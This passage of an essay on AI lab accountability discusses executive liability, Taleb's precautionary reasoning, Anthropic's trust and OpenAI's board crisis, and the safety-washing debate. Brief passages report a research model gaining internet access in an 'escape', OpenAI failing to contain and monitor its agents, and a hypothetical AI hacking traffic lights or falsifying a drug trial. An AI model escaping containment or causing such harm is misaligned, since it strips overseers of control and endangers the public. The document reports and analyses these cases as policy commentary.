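### Fines and prison

In the autumn of 2026, several writers called for AI executives to be personally liable. One of them, Tsetis, co-founded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in AI labs, including Anthropic and xAI. He writes that being legally responsible for what his customers swallowed kept him awake at night, and that this was a good thing. His safety checklist covered what to test, but his personal liability made him worry about what the list was missing. He points out that AI executives can be personally liable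 for misstating revenue to investors but risk nothing by releasing a dangerous system.

Tsetis has in mind penalties for leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

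In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) wants the people who run AI labs to risk prison. He sets extinction aside and considers more ordinary disasters, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic lights and causing fatal crashes, or falsifying a drug trial. He thinks existing law already covers such cases. He doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate the labs or prosecute them honestly, so he wants the states to act. Galloway mentions a harsher proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence and has threatened 20 years in prison for developers who break the ban.

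Prison has one clear advantage over damages, because a founder with $20 billion could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster but could serve a sentence, and no insurer can serve it for them. Prison is also the nearest modern equivalent to Hammurabi's penalty for builders.

American law has long been more willing to hold executives personally responsible for food and medicines than for software. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, and prosecutors did not have to show that he had meant to do anything wrong. The case is a precedent for convicting executives, but his fine was only $250, which is a weak deterrent.

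The usual objection to personal liability is that it would stifle innovation. Tsetis answers that liability helped his company, because customers would not have trusted its products otherwise. But he is one successful founder, and his experience doesn't tell us how many people the threat of liability deterred from starting companies. Liability might also drive out cautious executives, who would take the threat seriously, and leave their jobs to people who were sure that nothing could go wrong.

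A rule that punishes leaders for what they knew gives them a reason to avoid learning about risks. An executive might ask the safety team to raise its doubts by phone instead of in writing, or to stop looking for certain problems. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring written risk assessments and punishing executives who failed to commission them, but courts would then have to decide how thorough an assessment should have been.

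Baker's comparison with drunk driving shows that prosecutors still lack a test for dangerous AI models. The police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone, because the law sets a limit for alcohol and a breath test shows who is over it. Such arrests fit Taleb and Sandis's view that recklessness is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. Until a similar test exists for AI models, prosecutors will mostly have to wait for an accident and then persuade a jury that the executive should have expected it.

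### Why fear of death is not enough

None of these penalties would matter after human extinction, since there would be no courts to impose them, but the people who caused it would lose everything too. By Taleb's reasoning about reckless drivers, the prospect of that loss should make them careful.

Some people who run AI labs think the danger is real. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". By comparison, engineers design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure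 in fifty years.

Part of the explanation is self-deception. Inventors have often died of their own inventions. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. The supplement adds that people can state a probability of catastrophe without really expecting it to happen to them and their children. The founders of AI labs were also likely to be more optimistic than average, because the people most worried about superintelligence in 2015 mostly did not start companies to build it.

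Even a leader who understands the risk bears only a tiny share of the harm. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The leader personally faces a 1% risk of dying, which is roughly what climbers accept to reach the top of Everest. Many people would take that risk for fame, a fortune and a chance to shape history. Under Taleb's rule, the leader's share of the harm should be large enough to change the decision, but it can't exceed the leader's own death.

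Many leaders also believe that if they stopped, a rival would build the technology anyway. Musk said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He added that even if it turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction is 10% if they stay out of the race and 9% if they join, because their lab would be more careful than the others. Fear of death then gives them a reason to join, in addition to the money and influence. If five founders in turn reason this way and each is wrong, so that every new lab adds one percentage point of risk, the risk climbs from 10% to 15% while all five believe they are making themselves safer.

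The same person would prefer that nobody build the technology, which would keep the risk close to zero. Selfish fear is therefore a reason to support an agreement that binds every lab, but not a reason to stop alone. This may help explain why, as Galloway notes, the heads of leading labs were calling for a slowdown in September 2026. *Making Sense of the Death Race* treats the argument about rivals as only a small part of the explanation and puts more weight on optimism and habit. These motives are hard to tell apart because a person who wants to build something will readily believe that it is inevitable.

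Taleb's filter cannot work for extinction, because it needs bad risk-takers to fail one at a time while others carry on. Extinction would remove the reckless lab along with everyone who might have learned from its failure. Until then, a reckless lab's record looks much like a careful one's. A lab that runs a 1% risk of catastrophe every year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a lab ten times as safe has about a 99% chance. In the meantime, the reckless lab may have grown faster because it spent less on safety.

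### Precaution instead of exposure

Taleb has a different rule for cases like this. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), which he wrote with four co-authors, deals with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. It holds that nobody should take an action that might ruin society as a whole without near-certainty that it is safe, and that those who propose the action must supply the proof. This rule would apply however much skin they had in the game.

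If an action carries a probability p of ruin each time, the chance of surviving it n times is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Suppose each new generation of AI models had a 1% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving ten generations would be 90%, and a hundred, 37%. Each step might seem reasonable on its own, but the same reasoning would justify the next one. The result depends on the risk not falling quickly. If it started at 1% and halved with every generation, the total would never exceed 2%.

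The second argument is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinite harm is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Taleb and his co-authors therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for such risks. They accept it for harm that stays local, which is why they would severely restrict genetically modified crops but would not restrict nuclear power on these grounds. Advanced AI would come under the principle if it could cause extinction. A lab whose chief executive puts the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10% or more is far from meeting the burden of proof.

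Critics object that the principle leaves out the harm caused by not acting. Galloway describes an AI tool that helped reduce sepsis deaths at the Cleveland Clinic by 41%, and estimates that it could save more than 140,000 Americans a year if every hospital used it. The principle would allow that tool, which can't spread harm around the world, but would stop more powerful systems that might cure many more people.

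A deeper problem is that doing nothing can also end in ruin. A more capable AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise wipe us out. If both choices carry some probability of an infinite loss, multiplying the probability by the loss gives infinity for both, so we can't use the result to choose between them. We would have to compare the probabilities, as in the cost-benefit analysis that Taleb and his co-authors wanted to avoid. They also need some threshold for taking a danger seriously, since people have gone to court to stop a particle accelerator in case it created a black hole.

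The case for caution holds even if extinction is only finitely bad. If a year's delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would be worth it even if AI could have prevented all of those deaths. But a delay might not reduce the risk if only the more careful labs stopped.

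## Can boards, trusts and safety promises stand in for skin in the game?

Anthropic and OpenAI both give some control over the company to people who are not supposed to profit from it. In the earlier example, a lab's new model has a 2% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. A founder with 1.4% of the shares could expect to gain almost $1 billion by releasing it, while a trustee with no shares would gain nothing and so would have no financial reason to play down the risk.

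But the trustee wouldn't lose any money by approving the release either. Taleb's principle requires exposure to harm, and taking away the trustee's gains doesn't create that exposure. His filter, in which bad decision-makers are removed by their own losses, also fails because a trustee who makes a terrible decision doesn't go broke and can stay in the job.

Judges are the best counterexample to the idea that decision-makers need skin in the game. We want a judge to have no stake in a case, and we don't expect judges to share the punishment when they convict the wrong person. But judges have to give reasons, higher courts can overturn them, and the police enforce their decisions. A trustee with no stake in an AI lab needs similar oversight and enforcement.

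### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This allows directors to give up profit for safety but does little to make them do so. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company's legal form does not make directors accountable to the public, and gives this as a reason for creating the trust.

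According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before going public, the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the five trustee seats are filled. The trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Taleb would probably object to Bernanke in particular. He protested in 2009 when President Obama reappointed Bernanke, who had not seen the financial crisis coming.

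Another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The founders lose this control once the number of them in the company that holds the share has been below three for 90 days.

The trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors on paper, but they couldn't count on doing so in the months before the filing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust was entitled to choose four of seven directors, but one of its seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

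The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to override the trust. Many of them own a lot of shares, so they would have the most to gain from a release that the trust wanted to stop. Before the filing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried approved of that power, telling Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who fear removal will back down when investors strongly object. That reassures investors, but it also means the trust offers the public the least protection when safety is most expensive.

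The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge gives them less reason to chase a higher share price, but it reduces their possible gain and possible loss by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which gambles are worth taking for them. A founder who kept a fifth of a 1.4% stake would still expect to gain about $190 million from the dangerous release, instead of $950 million, while the public would bear nearly all of the harm. The founders may also care about the causes that would receive the money, in which case the pledged shares give them another reason to go ahead.

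The special share makes the pledge stranger from Taleb's point of view. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. As the founders donate more, they become more like the trustees, who have power over the company but little money at stake in it.

### OpenAI's foundation and the 2023 crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. The foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares, so the body that is meant to restrain the company gains financially when the company's value rises.

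According to Gioino, nearly every director of OpenAI's foundation also sits on the company's board, so directors who overruled the company would mostly be overruling themselves. Fried adds that Altman selected the current board. But OpenAI has one check that Anthropic lacks. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made safety conditions part of the restructuring and can go to court if the foundation ignores them.

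The old board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him had no shares in the company. The fourth, co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a large stake. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and offered to hire them. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

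The directors, most of whom had no financial stake in the company, were willing to dismiss Altman even though it would be very expensive. A board made up entirely of large shareholders might not have done so. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not make the decision stick because employees with a lot of money at stake could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

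This was less clearly a defeat for safety. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety had not caused his dismissal. The directors also gave employees almost no evidence for their decision, and a better-prepared board might have kept more employees on its side.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call people who can override investors in this way "self-appointed mission guardians" and find only one earlier example, at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop an Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next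 few months, though other things also affected the share price. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried thinks the OpenAI directors also achieved the opposite of their aim, since Altman stayed while they and many safety researchers left. Taleb's principle partly explains both failures. Most of the guardians did not have to bear the damage themselves, so they had less reason to ask whether their plan would work. But three companies are too few to support much of a theory. Giving the guardians shares would have made them less likely to put the mission first. It would make more sense to penalize them for approving something disastrous, though people of Bernanke's standing might then refuse to serve.

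### What does a lab lose by breaking its word?

Labs also ask the public to trust their statements about safety. Many of these are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. Cheap talk can be sincere, but a dishonest lab would say the same thing, so outsiders learn little from it. A costly signal, such as an objection that costs a risk evaluator $600,000, is more informative. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the lab would lose if its statement were false or it broke its promise.

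Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $2 billion to a lab, and the lab can earn it by promising not to release any model that fails certain tests. A careful lab has a 10% chance of eventually breaking the promise, and a careless one has a 60% chance. If breaking it costs $1 million, both labs will promise. If each lab must instead deposit $5 billion and forfeit it for breaking the promise, the careful lab expects to lose $500 million, so it still promises. The careless lab expects to lose $3 billion, more than the reputation is worth, so it doesn't.

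No lab has made a deposit like this. The labs make their main promises in safety frameworks, documents that say which dangerous abilities a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The labs write these themselves and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

Anthropic's 2023 framework committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, argued that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. A promise that a lab can withdraw before it becomes hard to keep is weak evidence of what the lab will do under pressure. These policies may still be sensible, because it is hard for one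 lab to stop alone.

Sometimes a lab doesn't keep its safety promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount, and by then OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Wang, Huang and colleagues checked promises more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about the commitments it made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

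A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because it may have done the work without publishing it, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. But if a company publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether it did the work, so it loses little by not doing it.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking these promises can now bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A negligence suit could cost more, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that courts can use voluntary safety standards to decide what counts as reasonable care.

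### The slowdown calls, the pause and the resignations

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Amodei wanted labs to let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic countries to coordinate their safety standards, and eventually the whole world to cooperate. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quotes the *Guardian*, he said Anthropic had already committed to letting the evaluators in.

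A lab risks very little by calling for everyone to slow down. If the others refuse, it carries on as before, and if they agree, it keeps its position relative to them. A leader terrified of extinction would make this offer, but so would one who only wanted good publicity. Bringing in evaluators is a more serious commitment because they might find something embarrassing, especially if they can publish it without the lab's permission.

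Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said that labs should wait to release products until they know the products are safe. He profits from fast development, but he has a point, because a lab that believes its own warnings can take some precautions without an agreement.

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of its intentions than a speech, because investors can sue over false statements in it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the prospectus that it will accept evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also says it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of improving AI. This is consistent with Amodei's call, but it shows that the call so far commits Anthropic only to accepting evaluators.

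OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Eleven days of delay are a real setback for a company in a race, so the pause was more than a promise. But it followed an accident, two months after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Another escape could have brought lawsuits and new laws, so even a lab that cared only about money might have stopped to fix the problem.

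*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra around the same time because it had failed the company's own safety tests. This is stronger evidence, since OpenAI gave up sales of a nearly finished product and could have kept quiet about the results. The cost was limited, though, because a later version of Astra was on sale by early December.

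Two employees gave up their own jobs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left soon afterwards. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was rushing from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

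People who resign give up a large salary and any unvested shares, and they may find it harder to get another job in the industry. Few would do this to give a warning they didn't believe. Taleb admires people who take such risks for others, and dedicated *Skin in the Game* partly to Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner who challenged the American car industry.

But making a sacrifice only shows that someone is sincere. A person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief, and the employees who stayed also had information about the risks. Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than his sacrifice alone would justify, because his job let him see how OpenAI worked and he described a specific fault that others could check.

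OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models while they run. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Outsiders can check whether the testers exist and what they found, but they have no way to check the claim about capability.

### The charge of safety-washing

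Safety-washing means presenting a company or its work as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. Ren, Basart and colleagues used the word in *Safetywashing* (2024) for a problem with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They scored dozens of models on general ability and checked how closely those scores tracked the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Several of the safety scores mostly rose with general ability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A lab could therefore build a more powerful model, do no extra safety work, and report progress on safety. Other benchmarks did not have this flaw. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, for example, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

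By 2026 critics were applying the charge to the labs' whole public message. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, said the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks companies should focus on containing and monitoring their AI agents. The Hugging Face break-in supports him, since OpenAI had failed to contain and monitor its own. But Mistral competes with those labs for customers, and Mensch loses nothing if the accusation is unfair.

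In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. She noted that tech executives' warnings came just as opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, called the warnings self-serving and said they worked as hype before the labs sold shares to the public.

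Altman responded by admitting part of the problem. He called the hacking incident a "wake-up call" for the industry and said people were right to be afraid of AI. Such admissions don't refute the critics, who accuse the labs of talking about danger instead of dealing with it.

Burry's claim is the easiest to test, because it implies that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. This would be an odd sales tactic, since companies such as car makers don't normally advertise the dangers of their products. If it worked, the largest technology companies would presumably use it too, but for years most of their leaders played down the risk. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos dismissed them. But in February 2015, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. This was months before he co-founded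 OpenAI, when he had no AI to sell, and he became more optimistic in public as the company grew.

The events of 2026 also fit badly with the hype theory. Lennard herself acknowledged that AI shares had fallen amid the warnings. Anthropic toned down its message when it wanted investors' money. Its prospectus does warn of existential risk, but Mowshowitz found the mentions brief and thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus because investors may sue over an omission, so those mentions are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

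The theory may fit the early years better. A lab that said it was building the most dangerous technology in history, and doing so more carefully than anyone else would, could attract idealistic researchers and donors who would not have joined or funded an ordinary software company. OpenAI recruited this way as a nonprofit. The warnings could have been sincere and still have helped attract staff and money.

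Lennard's objection holds even if every warning is sincere, because she doesn't claim to know what the executives believe. A chief executive can sincerely fear extinction in ten years and still be glad to talk about that instead of a lawsuit over a user's suicide. But both problems can get attention. A lab that let outsiders inspect its safety work and publish what they found would have to answer for its present failures as well as its predictions.
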